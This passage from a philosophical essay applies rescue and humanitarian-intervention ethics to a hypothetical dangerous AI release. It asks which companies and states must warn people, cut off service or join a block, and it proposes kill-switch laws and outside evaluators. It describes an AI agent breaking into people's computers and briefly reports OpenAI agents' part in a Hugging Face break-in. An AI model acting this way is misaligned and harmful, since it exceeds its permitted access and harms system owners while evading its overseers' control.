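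Singer also answers people who say that famine relief is the government's job. He argues that they have to show that their refusal to give will make the government act, and that otherwise they are letting some suffering continue. By the same reasoning, a company that leaves a dangerous AI release to the legislature has to show that its own inaction will make the legislature act.

Legal systems differ on whether to punish someone who ignores a drowning child. Germany and France make it a crime not to help in an emergency when one could do so without serious danger. England and most American states do not, unless the bystander has a special responsibility, such as a parent's. Steinhoff (2016), in *Is There a Duty to Militarily Intervene to Stop a Genocide?*, points out that even where the law punishes a failure to rescue, nobody has to attempt a rescue that carries a significant risk of drowning.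 These laws mainly concern accidents and sudden emergencies, so they would be hard to apply to a cloud company's decision to keep a customer.

### The claim that whoever may intervene must

Some writers on humanitarian intervention go further than Singer and hold that anyone permitted to intervene is obliged to. In 2001 an international commission proposed a "responsibility to protect" and treated every permissible intervention as obligatory, but Glanville observes in *Is Just Intervention Morally Obligatory?* that the commission said little to justify this. UN members endorsed a narrower version in 2005, under which outsiders share a responsibility to protect people from genocide and other mass atrocities when their own state manifestly fails to. Pattison notes that the 2005 text moved away from an obligation to intervene.

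Some philosophers have argued for a duty to intervene. Tan (2006), in *The Duty to Protect*, argues that if atrocities are severe enough to override a state's sovereignty, they should be severe enough to oblige other states to end them. John Lango made a similar case in 2001, putting the burden of proof on anyone who grants the right to intervene but denies the duty.

In a later book, which Steinhoff quotes, Pattison agrees with both of them. He finds it hard to believe that states did nothing wrong when they failed to tackle the genocide in Rwanda. He also derives the duty from basic human rights, from a general duty to prevent suffering, and from the part that people everywhere play in global institutions that lead to humanitarian crises.

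Glanville argues that the human right to life requires other people to protect its holder as well as to refrain from killing them. He follows the philosopher Henry Shue in assigning the main duty of protection to a person's own state, and "default duties" to outsiders when that state is unwilling or unable to act. Outsiders can often fulfil these duties through condemnation, diplomatic pressure or sanctions. But when military force is permissible as a last resort, no other effective means of protection is left, so Glanville concludes that the duty requires force.

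Kieran Oberman reaches the same conclusion from the burdens that a state imposes on its own people. *Bringing the myth to life*, a reply to him, summarises his "Cost Principle", under which a state may not make its citizens bear humanitarian burdens unless they have an independent duty to bear them. A war to rescue foreigners imposes heavy burdens on taxpayers and soldiers. If the state may impose them, the citizens must already have a duty to bear them, so the war is not optional.

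If these arguments apply to armies, they should apply to companies too. A company would then have a duty to cut off a developer whenever the danger was grave enough to justify doing so.

### A liberty is not yet a duty

Steinhoff denies that a permission to act implies a duty to act. He relies on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between claim-rights and liberties. A claim-right puts somebody else under a duty, as my right not to be punched puts you under a duty not to punch me. A liberty is only the absence of a duty to refrain. When two people agree to a boxing match, each gives up the claim-right not to be punched and gains a liberty to punch the other, but neither acquires a duty to punch.

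Forfeiture likewise can permit an act without requiring it. In Steinhoff's example, Joan dislikes Paul's nose and is trying to shoot him dead. Robert can stop her at no risk to himself, but only by killing her. Joan has forfeited her claim against being killed, so Robert may kill her, but it does not follow that he must. Many Western states excuse conscientious objectors from military service because they are unwilling to kill, and Steinhoff thinks it would be odd to excuse them and yet require Robert to kill.

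This refutes Pattison's statement that the duty is a "logical corollary" of the right. It is a weaker objection to the duty itself, because a duty to wade into a pond to save a drowning child comes from the child's need and the small sacrifice required, not from the liberty to wade in. The appeal to conscientious objection also depends on the act being a killing. A company that would only have to stop renting out processors could hardly object on the same ground.

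Steinhoff gives a second example against Tan, who holds that the need to protect people both removes the offending state's sovereignty and obliges outsiders to intervene. Jack throws a child into a dangerous river. Jill can swim, while Jack and Bill cannot, but Bill has a gun. Bill could save the child by forcing Jill into the water, but Steinhoff thinks this would violate her rights. If Jack could swim, Bill could force him in without violating his rights. The child's need is the same in both cases, so it must be Jack's offence that removes his right not to be forced. Jill has committed no offence, so the reason Jack may be forced does not by itself explain why she must help.

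However, the river might kill Jill. If it were calm and shallow, most people would think that she ought to go in, and some would think that Bill may push her in. The example therefore shows that a bystander's duty, if there is one, needs a separate explanation from the offender's loss of rights. In the release case, the developer's actions may explain why others are permitted to interfere with it, but they do not explain why a cloud company on another continent would be required to.

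### Saving many by harming a few

In a harder example for the defenders, Joan is trying to kill Paul and 20 other innocent people, and Robert can stop her only by throwing a grenade that will also kill her three-year-old daughter and a bystander. Most German lawyers would say that he may not throw it, because under German law an emergency does not justify killing innocent people. Some American states seem to allow it, under a defence that lets people choose the lesser of two evils.

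If Robert does have a lesser-evil justification, and every permissible rescue is obligatory, he *must* throw the grenade and kill a small child. Steinhoff finds this implausible. He compares Robert's case with that of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, and that a person may divert the trolley but doesn't have to. Laurie Calhoun, another critic of obligatory intervention, argues that if unintended civilian deaths in war are merely permissible, it must also be permissible to be a pacifist.

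Steinhoff adds that virtually every Western legal system recognises a lesser-evil justification, but that none recognises a lesser-evil *obligation*. He takes this as a probable sign of widely shared moral beliefs. This is fairly weak evidence, since English law does not require a stranger to save the child in the pond either, yet hardly anyone thinks it acceptable to walk past. Legislators may also have practical reasons for never ordering private citizens to kill, such as the likelihood that frightened people will misjudge the situation.

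The defenders' best answer is Frowe's argument in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*. She starts from the ordinary duty to rescue, which lapses only if the rescue would burden the rescuer too much or violate somebody's rights. In her view, a person with a lesser-evil justification infringes the rights of the innocent without violating them, so if the burden on the rescuer is also small, the duty still holds. The person at the switch must therefore turn the trolley. Lillehammer (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, defends the more common view that turning it is optional.

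Frowe and defenders of the common view disagree about what effect an innocent person's right still has once something weightier has overridden it. On Frowe's account, it no longer blocks the duty to rescue. A defender of the common view can reply that the right still matters to the person who has to do the harming, who may decline to cause an innocent death even when causing it would be justified. This reply seems convincing in Robert's case, but less so as the numbers grow. It would be hard to excuse someone who declined to divert a trolley from a million people to one. So even if harming the few becomes a duty at some ratio of people saved to people harmed, it probably becomes permissible at a much lower one.

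### The cost to the rescuer

People have a duty to rescue strangers only when the sacrifice is small or reasonable. Glanville finds this limit in Cicero, who condemned people who fail to obstruct an injustice but held that they owe strangers only help that does the helper no harm. Steinhoff argues that too great a sacrifice removes the duty entirely, because someone who would have lost an arm saving a stranger owes no compensation for staying out, whereas someone who breaks a promise for a good reason often does.

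Wars easily exceed this limit because soldiers die in them. Pattison replies that soldiers can now expect humanitarian missions when they enlist. Steinhoff imagines an actor who keeps sending his bodyguards into gang fights to save passers-by. A new bodyguard refuses to go because his contract covers only the actor's safety. Steinhoff thinks the bodyguard is entitled to refuse, even if he knew about the actor's habit. Steinhoff also argues that a government could usually save far more strangers by spending the money on food and medicine instead of war.

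Most defenders accept some such limit. Tesón requires rescue from tyranny or anarchy only when the burden is reasonable, and Pattison puts it similarly. *Humanitarian Intervention as a Duty* argues that the heavy personal burden of intervening does not undermine the responsibility to protect. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about which interventions fall within the limit.

Oberman tries to get around this problem. Steinhoff objects that a pilot on a justified bombing mission is permitted to kill bystanders who have no duty to die for it, so people may sometimes impose burdens that others need not accept. This objection counts against a principle about burdens imposed on anyone, but not clearly against the narrower version in *Bringing the myth to life*, which covers only what a state imposes on its own citizens. However, that paper also offers three cases in which a war would still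 be optional. Either way, the principle applies poorly to companies, because shareholders can sell their shares far more easily than citizens can leave their country.

The condition that acting must require little sacrifice matters much less for the milder responses to an AI release. Steinhoff's argument covers only military force, and he points out that a state that declines to fight can still try other means. When a company turns a customer away, nobody dies and no aid is diverted from the hungry. The company loses income and perhaps faces a lawsuit. A large cloud company can easily absorb the loss of one customer, but that loss might close a small hosting site. Singer's strong principle would still require the sacrifice, since a small company's survival matters less than serious injury to a thousand people. His moderate principle might not, because the employees would lose their jobs.

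Promises and official roles can create duties where the general duty of rescue does not apply. Steinhoff accepts that mercenaries who sign a contract to defend a threatened minority must defend it, other things being equal, and that a government may have to intervene abroad if its soldiers are willing and enough of its citizens want it to. A company that has promised its customers protection against intruders has a duty to keep the agent out of their systems. Each of the two foreign states in the release case owes its own citizens more protection than it owes strangers, and the agent can reach those citizens across the border.

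### Having helped to create the danger

English law lets a passer-by at the pond walk on, but it can require someone who helped create the danger, for example by leaving the gate open, to act. In 1983 the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a squatter who had fallen asleep smoking, woken to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room to go back to sleep. Although he had started the fire by accident, having started it gave him a duty to do something about it. Similarly, under international law, a state that assists another's violation may itself commit a wrongful act, according to *Violations of international law*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia.

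Companies and researchers can contribute to a dangerous release by publishing the methods behind it, supplying chips, hosting the weights, or rushing out their own systems, which pressures competitors to do the same. If these contributions create duties, many actors owe more than bystanders do.

Steinhoff criticises an argument of this kind that Pattison takes from the philosopher Thomas Pogge. Pogge holds that people throughout the world are implicated in global institutions that cause severe deprivation, and so must help remedy it. Steinhoff replies that it is doubtful whether those institutions harm the poor, that citizens are not automatically responsible for what their states do, and that being implicated in a harm does not by itself create a duty to repair it.

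The squatter's case shows that a person can acquire such a duty even if they did nothing wrong at first. But Steinhoff is right that involvement alone is not enough, since nearly everyone is indirectly involved in nearly everything. The squatter's duty was so clear because he had caused this particular fire, knew about it, and could still act.

By these standards, publishing a general training method creates only a weak duty. The method helps careful and careless developers alike, and the researcher can seldom foresee the harm or take the method back. A chip maker's duty is similarly weak when it sells to the general market, but stronger when it is about to ship to a buyer it knows will run the dangerous agent. Racing is harder to judge because a company that rushes its releases may lead a rival to cut its testing, but the rival still chooses to do so. This probably creates a duty to stop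 rushing more readily than a duty to deal with what the rival has released.

The duty to act is clearest for a site that hosts the weights. If it keeps them available after seeing the evidence, it knows what it is helping to spread and can stop at any time. Stopping would end its own part in the danger, so the burden of acting excuses it less than it would excuse someone who was only a rescuer. Similarly, a driver who discovers that the brakes have failed must stop driving, even if the repair is expensive.

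Eight of the ten actors in the release case supply something the agent uses, and the other two are states with citizens to protect. So none of them is quite like the stranger at the pond, who has no prior connection to the danger or to the child.

### Can a mere risk create a duty?

In Singer's pond example, the child will certainly drown without help, but a dangerous AI release will probably not cause a disaster even if nobody acts. Singer says people have no duty to give aid unless it is likely to be effective. Read strictly, this means nobody has a duty to block a release if doing so has only a one in ten chance of preventing a disaster.

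He was writing about aid to countries whose population policies would undo its effects, and a general rule of that kind would excuse people who ought to act. Someone who smells gas in a stairwell ought to report it, even though an explosion is unlikely, because the possible harm is great and a telephone call takes little effort. A risk can therefore create a duty, and how much that duty requires depends on the likelihood and size of the harm and the burden of preventing it.

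The odds matter more when prevention hurts someone else. Suppose the 10,000 possible victims in the release case are known individuals. The block lowers each one's risk from 20% to 10%, but makes serious harm certain for each of the 100 patients and others who depend on the agent. If the victims could instead be any 10,000 of 100 million people, the block lowers each person's risk by only one in 100,000.

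Some philosophers think we should compare such claims one person at a time. On that view, each of the 100 has much more at stake than anyone the block protects. Others add the claims together, and then the block looks far better, since it spares an expected 1,000 people. Comparing claims one by one could rule out a precaution that saved an entire city but harmed one person, while adding them up makes it easy to justify sacrificing a few people for small reductions in everyone else's risk. Someone who gives weight to both concerns can reasonably think the block is permissible without thinking it wrong to decline to join.

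### Which responses are obligatory

The duty to warn is strong because anyone with good evidence about the agent can usually pass it to the developer, officials and the people at risk with little sacrifice. Even Singer's moderate principle requires this. If the details would teach others to misuse the agent, the person with the evidence can publish the conclusion and share the details privately. The duty may be weaker for an employee who would lose their livelihood by speaking than for a company, because it applies only when the sacrifice is small.

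A supplier's duty to refuse service on its own is also fairly strong, mainly because it would otherwise keep contributing to the danger. There is an exception when people rely on the service. A cloud company that encouraged a hospital to depend on the agent also has a duty to the patients, and should normally help the hospital switch before cutting off service. This exception grows as other suppliers withdraw, because the hospital then has fewer alternatives.

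The duty to join a block of all ten actors is weak at most. If the block harmed nobody, joining would be obligatory on almost any account of rescue, since a modest loss of business would spare an expected 1,000 people. But the block would also harm 100 people, which weakens the duty. The ratio is almost the same in Steinhoff's grenade example, where Robert would save 21 people and kill two innocents. The companies have a better case than Robert in that most of them would be withdrawing their own help, which is easier to justify than blowing someone up. Their case is worse in that Robert would certainly save the 21, while the block will most likely harm the 100 without saving anyone.

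On Frowe's view, the group may still have to go ahead if the block is the lesser evil and requires little sacrifice from its members. Her critics would leave the choice to each actor. The suppliers have more reason to join because they contributed to the danger, though any promises they made to the patients weaken that case. The block can therefore be permissible without being clearly obligatory. An actor that stays out must still warn people and look for safer ways to end its own contribution to the danger.

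People ordinarily have no duty to break into someone else's system, even if some break-ins are permissible. A duty to prevent harm can demand only a small sacrifice, and a person who broke in would risk prison. They would also harm the 100 by attacking systems on which the 100 depend. The same reasoning rules out a duty on private actors to use force. A government differs because its soldiers may have agreed to take such risks and it must protect its citizens, but it would still have to show that force was permissible.

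## Who must act when many could?

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

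This kind of inaction may be unusual. Perez cites a 2020 study of security-camera footage by Richard Philpot and colleagues, who found that at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, relies on older research which found that the more people are near someone who collapses in the street, the less likely it is that anybody helps. The two findings concern different emergencies, and a fight is harder than a collapse to mistake for something harmless. A victim can also be likely to get help even when each bystander is unlikely to give it. If six bystanders each have a one in three chance of helping, independently of one another, the victim has a 91% chance that at least one will.

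Miller suggests that a crowd might let someone die because people take each other's inaction as a sign that nothing is seriously wrong, and as a guide to how they should behave. Nobody in particular will have to answer for the death either. Companies watching a dangerous AI release could misread each other's inaction in the same way. A cloud company that sees two competitors still serving the AI agent may assume that their experts have found it safe, while the competitors assume the same about its experts.

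Any one of the riders could have stopped the escalator, but in the release case no single actor can achieve much, because the agent's users can turn to the others.

### Can people who are not a group have a duty?

Philosophers often discuss this problem using an example from a 1970 paper by Virginia Held, who asked whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible. In the version in Schmid's *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (2016), a bully attacks a defenceless person in a subway car. The bully is stronger than any one passenger, but two passengers together could stop him. Held thinks we would rightly blame the passengers for failing to act as a group.

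Two common assumptions, set out in *Joint Moral Duties* (Schwenkenbecher 2014), make it hard to say who had the duty: only agents can have duties, and an agent can have a duty to do only what it is able to do. The strangers in the subway car were not a single agent, because they had no way of making decisions as a group. Each passenger was an agent, but none could subdue the bully alone. So it seems that nobody had a duty to stop the attack.

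One response is to accept this and give each passenger more modest duties, such as speaking to the others and doing a share of whatever they agree on. Stephanie Collins argues along these lines that the members of an unorganised group can have a duty to form one that can act. Schwenkenbecher agrees that this is sometimes necessary, but thinks an account based only on individual duties is incomplete, because if all the passengers walk away, each has failed to do a small part but nobody has failed in a duty to save the victim.

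She therefore proposes that several agents can have a duty together if they can fulfil it together. In 2011, it took eight passers-by to lift a burning car off a trapped motorcyclist, who survived. On her view, they had a joint duty to lift the car, and each had an individual duty to help. The crowd does not have to be an agent, because the joint duty belongs to the people in it. She also draws on Bill Wringe, who argues that one shared obligation explains the individual duties better than a list of unconnected obligations does.

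Held spreads the blame for a group's failure over all its members, and Schmid points out a difficulty with this. Suppose one passenger calls the police and asks the others for help, but they all look away. This passenger did nothing wrong but still belongs to the group that failed to act. Schmid concludes that the passengers can fail together if they are jointly aware of what is happening, but that the blame then falls on those who refused to help.

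The ten actors in the release case are better placed than the passengers because companies and governments already have ways of making decisions and can easily contact one another. The philosophical accounts largely agree on what the actors must do in practice. Schwenkenbecher says that people in such a situation must find out whether they can act together and, if they cannot, either make joint action possible or help in some other way. The accounts differ mainly in what they imply if all ten ignore the danger. If only individual duties exist, each actor has failed to contact the others, whereas if they had a joint duty to block the agent, they have together failed the people it harms. Schwenkenbecher thinks that joint duties rarely arise among strangers. There is a joint duty here only if blocking the agent is worth the harm to the 100 people who depend on it.

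### Principles for choosing who acts

A duty is unassigned when it falls on "someone" or "everyone" and nobody has settled who must carry it out. Miller describes two ways to assign such a duty. Someone with authority can give people tasks, as a police officer does on arriving at an accident. Otherwise, people need shared norms about whose job it is.

Miller considers several such norms for human rights disasters. States might be responsible for their own region, for culturally similar countries, for their former colonies, or for emergencies that call for their particular expertise. These norms can conflict and can distribute the burden arbitrarily. Switzerland, for example, has built its armed forces to defend its own territory and can contribute little abroad. If only capacity mattered, a country could avoid the duty by never acquiring the means to help. A cloud company could similarly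 avoid it by making sure it cannot find out what its customers are running.

Miller expects a "protection gap" to remain, in which victims have a legitimate claim to protection but everyone able to protect them may legitimately refuse because the burden is too great. Once a disaster is clearly severe enough, he would follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's maxim "who can, should", since he thinks purely humanitarian crises attract too few volunteers rather than too many. A shortage of volunteers is less certain with AI, because a company might be eager to help block a competitor.

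Pattison gives the duty to the most legitimate available intervener, which for him mainly means the one most likely to succeed. If it declines, the duty passes to the next most legitimate. In 2006 he ranked NATO first, followed by individual states and coalitions, the UN's own forces, and regional organisations. His rule has the advantage of giving a definite answer whenever people can agree on the ranking.

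*Who Should Intervene?*, an essay in *Res Publica*, objects that giving the duty to the most legitimate state can be unfair. If five states score 80, 79, 78, 77 and 76 for legitimacy, the first must carry out the whole intervention although the others are nearly as suitable. Pattison replies that the others could take on different burdens, such as paying for it. The essay responds that money does not straightforwardly make up for soldiers' lives. But Pattison's reply works better for most responses to an AI release, because the main burden on companies is lost income. If one cloud company is best placed to act, the others can share its losses.

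The essay also criticises Pattison for ignoring history. If two states would be equally effective but only one helped to cause the atrocities, that state seems to have the stronger duty. The essay's example is Belgium, whose colonial rule probably worsened the conflict that led to the Rwandan genocide. The philosopher Cécile Fabre has pointed out that people may resist help from a country that has wronged them, making it a less effective rescuer. This problem hardly matters for a site that hosts the agent's weights, since its main duty is to stop spreading them.

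The essay proposes comparing the strength of each state's claim to refuse. The claim is weaker if the state could contribute more, if it helped cause the atrocities, or if its ability to intervene comes from resources obtained through past injustice. An excessive burden excuses a state entirely. Smaller burdens matter only when choosing between states that would be about equally effective.

This resembles the more general idea that people who benefit from a wrong should help to put it right. A company that has earned money from the agent has a weaker claim to keep all of it while others bear the harm. But benefit seems a better guide to who should pay than to who should act, because a shareholder may have gained more from the agent than anyone else and still have no way to limit it.

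### Do companies inherit the duty when governments fail?

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe a view on which states have the first duty to secure human rights, but when they fail, the duty spreads to others in what the philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls "waves of duty". On this view, the duty eventually reaches whoever is most able to help, and if helping requires advanced technology, it reaches the people who control that technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh include engineers, company leaders, investors and policymakers in this group.

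They write about sharing the benefits of technology, and begin with the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and children died in difficult births. The closest parallel in the release case would be a rival developer that knows how to detect the agent's break-ins and keeps the method to itself. The argument supports a duty to share the method with people at risk. It gives less support to a duty to block the agent, because blocking it takes away something other people depend on.

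*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives a more practical account of what businesses and other organisations can do. It draws on literature, interviews and five tabletop exercises, and concludes that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of the most powerful AI in time. Developers and cloud providers could have dedicated risk teams and formal procedures for reporting problems to senior staff. Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business, while employers, unions and community organisations could help people through the changes AI brings.

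These early findings about what is useful and feasible are not enough to establish a duty. But reporting procedures would help with the assignment problem inside companies. A cloud company may employ thousands of people who could each notice a warning about the agent, and someone has to have the job of acting on it.

Companies can also influence one another, but John Ruggie, who drew up the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, denied that such leverage alone creates a responsibility. Under the principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company is responsible for addressing harm that it causes or contributes to, or that is directly linked to its products or services through its business relationships. Its leverage then affects what it should do about that harm. Ruggie feared that if ability alone created responsibility, large companies in weak states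 would take over more and more of the government's work, and the government would have less reason to do it.

The legal scholar Stepan Wood argued in 2012 that a company's leverage can give it a responsibility to act even if it did nothing to cause the harm. This responsibility arises only when the threat to human rights is substantial, the company has a morally significant connection to the wrongdoer or the victims, and it can make an appreciable difference with only a modest burden on itself.

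Both views probably require the eight companies in the release case to do something, since each supplies something the agent uses. The views are more likely to differ on an eleventh company, which only buys accounting software from the developer but is an important customer. It has no responsibility for the agent on Ruggie's view, but on Wood's it may have to threaten to take its business elsewhere. Wood seems right about a danger this serious, because his conditions are close to those for an ordinary duty of rescue. Ruggie's concern is a good reason not to rely on companies permanently.

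### What states owe under international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law. It holds that if delay could have irreversible consequences, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. They consider this a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life, which they think requires states to protect people against threats. On their argument, a state may not wait for proof that AI could cause extinction before it regulates.

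Lawyers still dispute exactly what the precautionary principle requires, and it gives little guidance when the precaution would itself do serious harm, as the block would. But the release case does not depend on the principle, because the two foreign states know that the risk is 20%. If the right to life requires states to protect people from known dangers, these two states cannot use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction.

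An obligation to regulate at home is also different from an obligation to intervene abroad, and a state can consistently accept the first while denying the second. The developer's country would have to pass the law it lacks, and each foreign state would have to protect people within its own borders, for example by ordering local companies to stop supplying the agent. Neither foreign state would clearly have to act against the developer itself. Miller rejects a general legal obligation to intervene in humanitarian disasters abroad, because states must be able to judge what they can reasonably ask of their own citizens.

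### Promises, and what to do when others do less

A promise made before an emergency can settle who must act. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

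OpenAI's promise to give way to a careful competitor does not oblige it to stop a careless one, and it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a competitor is careful enough. But the promise does address one cause of dangerous releases, which is that companies rush because they fear coming second.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A defender of the change could argue that a pause by one careful company may achieve nothing if a less careful one takes its place. A critic could reply that companies are under the most pressure to cut corners when they are close to their competitors, which is when the new condition lets Anthropic continue.

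Whether other people's behaviour excuses someone depends on what that person is being asked to do. One person cannot lift a burning car, so someone whose companions have left has no duty to keep trying. But a driver may not race through a village just because other drivers do. Competition could therefore excuse a company for continuing research that is itself reasonably safe, but it does not excuse releasing a model the company has good reason to think dangerous. The hardest cases lie in between, where a company takes somewhat greater risks because it believes its influence will make the industry safer.

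Schmid discusses an example from Sara Rachel Chant that resembles such a race. Three people are pointing guns at one another while a child nearby is dying of thirst. They could save the child if each gave up a last sip of water, but none of them can safely lower their gun. Chant thinks they are responsible for the child's death together, although none of them is responsible individually. Schmid adds that the failure seems to be their own because they chose to threaten each other instead of helping. Companies in a race have less of an excuse, since they can negotiate and their leaders are unlikely to risk their lives by stopping.

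Philosophers also disagree about whether people must do more than their fair share when others do less. Suppose two children are drowning and two swimmers could each save one, but one swimmer walks away. If the other could easily save both children, it would be hard to defend her saving only one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh similarly allow that technologists may have to "pick up the slack" when others fail to help.

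In the release case, those who do their part often cannot make up for someone who does not. If one of three cloud companies keeps serving the agent, the other two cannot compensate by refusing more firmly. They can still put pressure on that company, warn people at risk and help them secure their computers. The company's refusal to cooperate does not entitle the other two to start serving the agent again.

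### Building the authority that is missing

If private enforcement has the defects Locke and Kant describe, people who would otherwise have to rely on it have a reason to create an authorised body. According to Miller's summary, Allen Buchanan holds that everyone has a natural duty to help ensure that all people have institutions to protect their basic rights, provided the burden is not excessive. Steinhoff denies that states have any duty to create institutions that would legally oblige them to intervene.

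Steinhoff is writing about military intervention, which carries different burdens from an AI agreement. Miller thinks citizens could reasonably agree in advance to help other countries after floods and famines, because they might need such help themselves and the expense would be moderate. They have less reason to promise military help, since citizens of stable countries do not expect to need rescuing from a civil war. An agreement on dangerous AI releases would be more like one on floods, because any country's computer systems could be attacked and the usual response would be to suspend a service rather than send soldiers.

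In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for part of this in a public letter. According to Perez, they wanted an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and agreeing on checkpoints as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting the evaluators.

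Pacing development would not settle who may stop a running system, so Perez wants the law to require a working means of stopping an agent at each point where it can be halted. He also wants emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents use, and he wants regulators and independent evaluators to have access to evidence. He expects complex AI systems to fail whatever the pace of development, so he thinks such laws are necessary.

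The duty may require a junior employee only to sign a letter, but the head of a company can do more. Amodei or Altman could sign a contract that allows an independent body to suspend their company's models. Evaluators may discover a danger but have no power to stop it. It would be better for a public body to set the pace of development than for the leading companies to agree on it among themselves, because a general slowdown could protect their lead.

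### The ten actors

In the release case, the different principles select different actors:

| Principle | Who has the strongest duty | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | The two hosting sites, followed by the cloud companies and rival developers whose services the agent uses | What the two states owe |
| Capacity | Whoever could reduce the danger most, perhaps the cloud companies | Who acts when each depends on the others |
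| Role | The two states, towards people within their borders | Who protects everyone else |
| Promise | Any company that promised its customers protection | Who acts if nobody promised anything |
| Benefit | Companies that profit from the agent | Whether they must act or only pay |
| Legitimacy | The most suitable actor available | How one actor could succeed alone |

This disagreement matters less than it seems, because the duties to warn people and to stop contributing to the danger apply without anyone assigning them. For example, each site hosting the weights must take them down whether or not other sites do.

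The problem of assigning the duty to act remains for the joint block. Suppose that ten actors together lower the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%, and that each contributes equally. Each then lowers it by one percentage point, which spares an expected 100 people. If the harm to the people who depend on the agent also divides equally, each actor harms ten of them. With effects of this size, an actor could hardly claim that its own part was too small to matter.

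But the block might work only if all ten join, since users could otherwise move to whichever supplier was left. A block by only nine would then achieve nothing and might still cut some patients off from their treatment. Even if each of the other nine is independently 90% likely to join, the chance that all of them will is only 39%, so an actor would be right to hesitate before going first.

The ten can largely avoid this problem by each committing to join only if all the others do. This differs from Anthropic's condition for pausing, because helping to block a release is pointless if the block needs all ten and one is missing, whereas a company's own dangerous release is harmful whatever its competitors do.

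Somebody still has to ask for the commitments. The two states seem best placed, because they do not compete with the developer for customers and can give orders to companies within their borders. If they do nothing, any of the companies could ask, and Walzer's maxim then seems right, since organising a meeting takes little effort. The others should at least say honestly whether they would join. They may have no duty to agree, given the harm to the 100.

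If a hosting site tries to organise the block and nobody responds, it is like the subway passenger whom everyone ignored. It is not to blame for the lack of a block, but it still has to take down the weights.

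## What makes a self-selected group's response legitimate, and what does the group owe?

Suppose enough of the ten actors agree to form a group and block the agent. People could object that the block does more harm than good, that it breaks the law, or that this group should not have been the one to decide. The last objection can be fair even when the decision is right. A teacher who marks her own son's exam may give him the mark he deserves without breaking any law, but somebody else should have marked it.

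A response can pass any of these tests and fail the others. The block might be the lesser evil and still be an illegal agreement among competitors. A state might lawfully order the same block solely to protect a local company. The group's standing matters in practice because most people cannot check the decision themselves. A hospital told that its agent is dangerous will reasonably ask who says so and what they stand to gain.

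### Qualities that add up

Pattison treats an intervener's legitimacy as a matter of degree. Several qualities contribute to it, and an intervener that lacks some of them may still act if the others add up to an adequate total. The usual form of just war theory is stricter, because it holds that a war is unjust if it fails any single test, such as being a last resort.

Effectiveness matters most and is the only quality an intervener must have. It depends on how the results people could reasonably expect beforehand compare with what would happen without the intervention. Pattison counts the effects on people in the country concerned, on the intervener's own citizens and on everyone else, and requires the total to be positive. An intervener is more likely to succeed if it has enough resources, a workable strategy and the commitment to finish, and if it acts in time. When a huge benefit is very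 likely, effectiveness can be enough by itself. The block in the release case does not meet this condition, because it has only a one in ten chance of preventing the disaster.

Legitimacy also depends on how the intervener behaves. Pattison would forbid an intervener to kill civilians and would limit the harm it may do even to enemy fighters. He would also forbid it to use conscripts or child soldiers, or to expose its own soldiers to excessive, avoidable harm. He accepts that other considerations can occasionally outweigh these rules. In the release case, the people who depend on the agent are the closest equivalent to civilians, so harming 100 of them would count heavily against the group. The harm would count less if the group had warned the hospitals and helped them switch instead of cutting them off overnight.

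An intervener should also represent its own people, since they pay for the intervention and some of them may die in it. Pattison cites an estimate that the Kosovo campaign, including the peacekeeping and rebuilding that followed, cost $48 billion. He adds that people should have some control over what their own government does, which is why British protesters said the invasion of Iraq was "not in our name". These arguments apply fully to the two foreign states but only partly to companies. A company is not the government of its shareholders or employees, but both have some claim to be heard because shareholders supply the money and employees do the work.

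The people an intervention affects have their own claim to a say in it, because it can injure them, leave them hungry or cut off their running water. Pattison gives most weight to the victims of the atrocities, some to bystanders whom the intervention would harm, and none to those who take part in the atrocities. Tesón would listen only to the victims. Pattison's version is better because Tesón's would mean ignoring the patients in the release case.

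An intervener that cannot ask these people directly can ask refugees or reliable aid organisations. In a Red Cross survey of people in several war-affected countries, 66% wanted more international intervention in humanitarian crises and 17% wanted less. People may want help but object to who provides it, as many Somalis did in 2005 when they learned that the peacekeepers might be Ethiopian. A group of AI companies could ask hospital staff and patients' associations similar questions within days.

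On Pattison's account, world opinion adds nothing to an intervention's legitimacy. People elsewhere usually neither pay for the intervention nor suffer from it, so he gives them a say only if it burdens them, for example by driving refugees into their country. This exclusion is hard to maintain for open weights, because if anyone who relies on a networked computer could be among the 10,000 people harmed, most people are possible victims and his reasons for consulting victims apply to them too.

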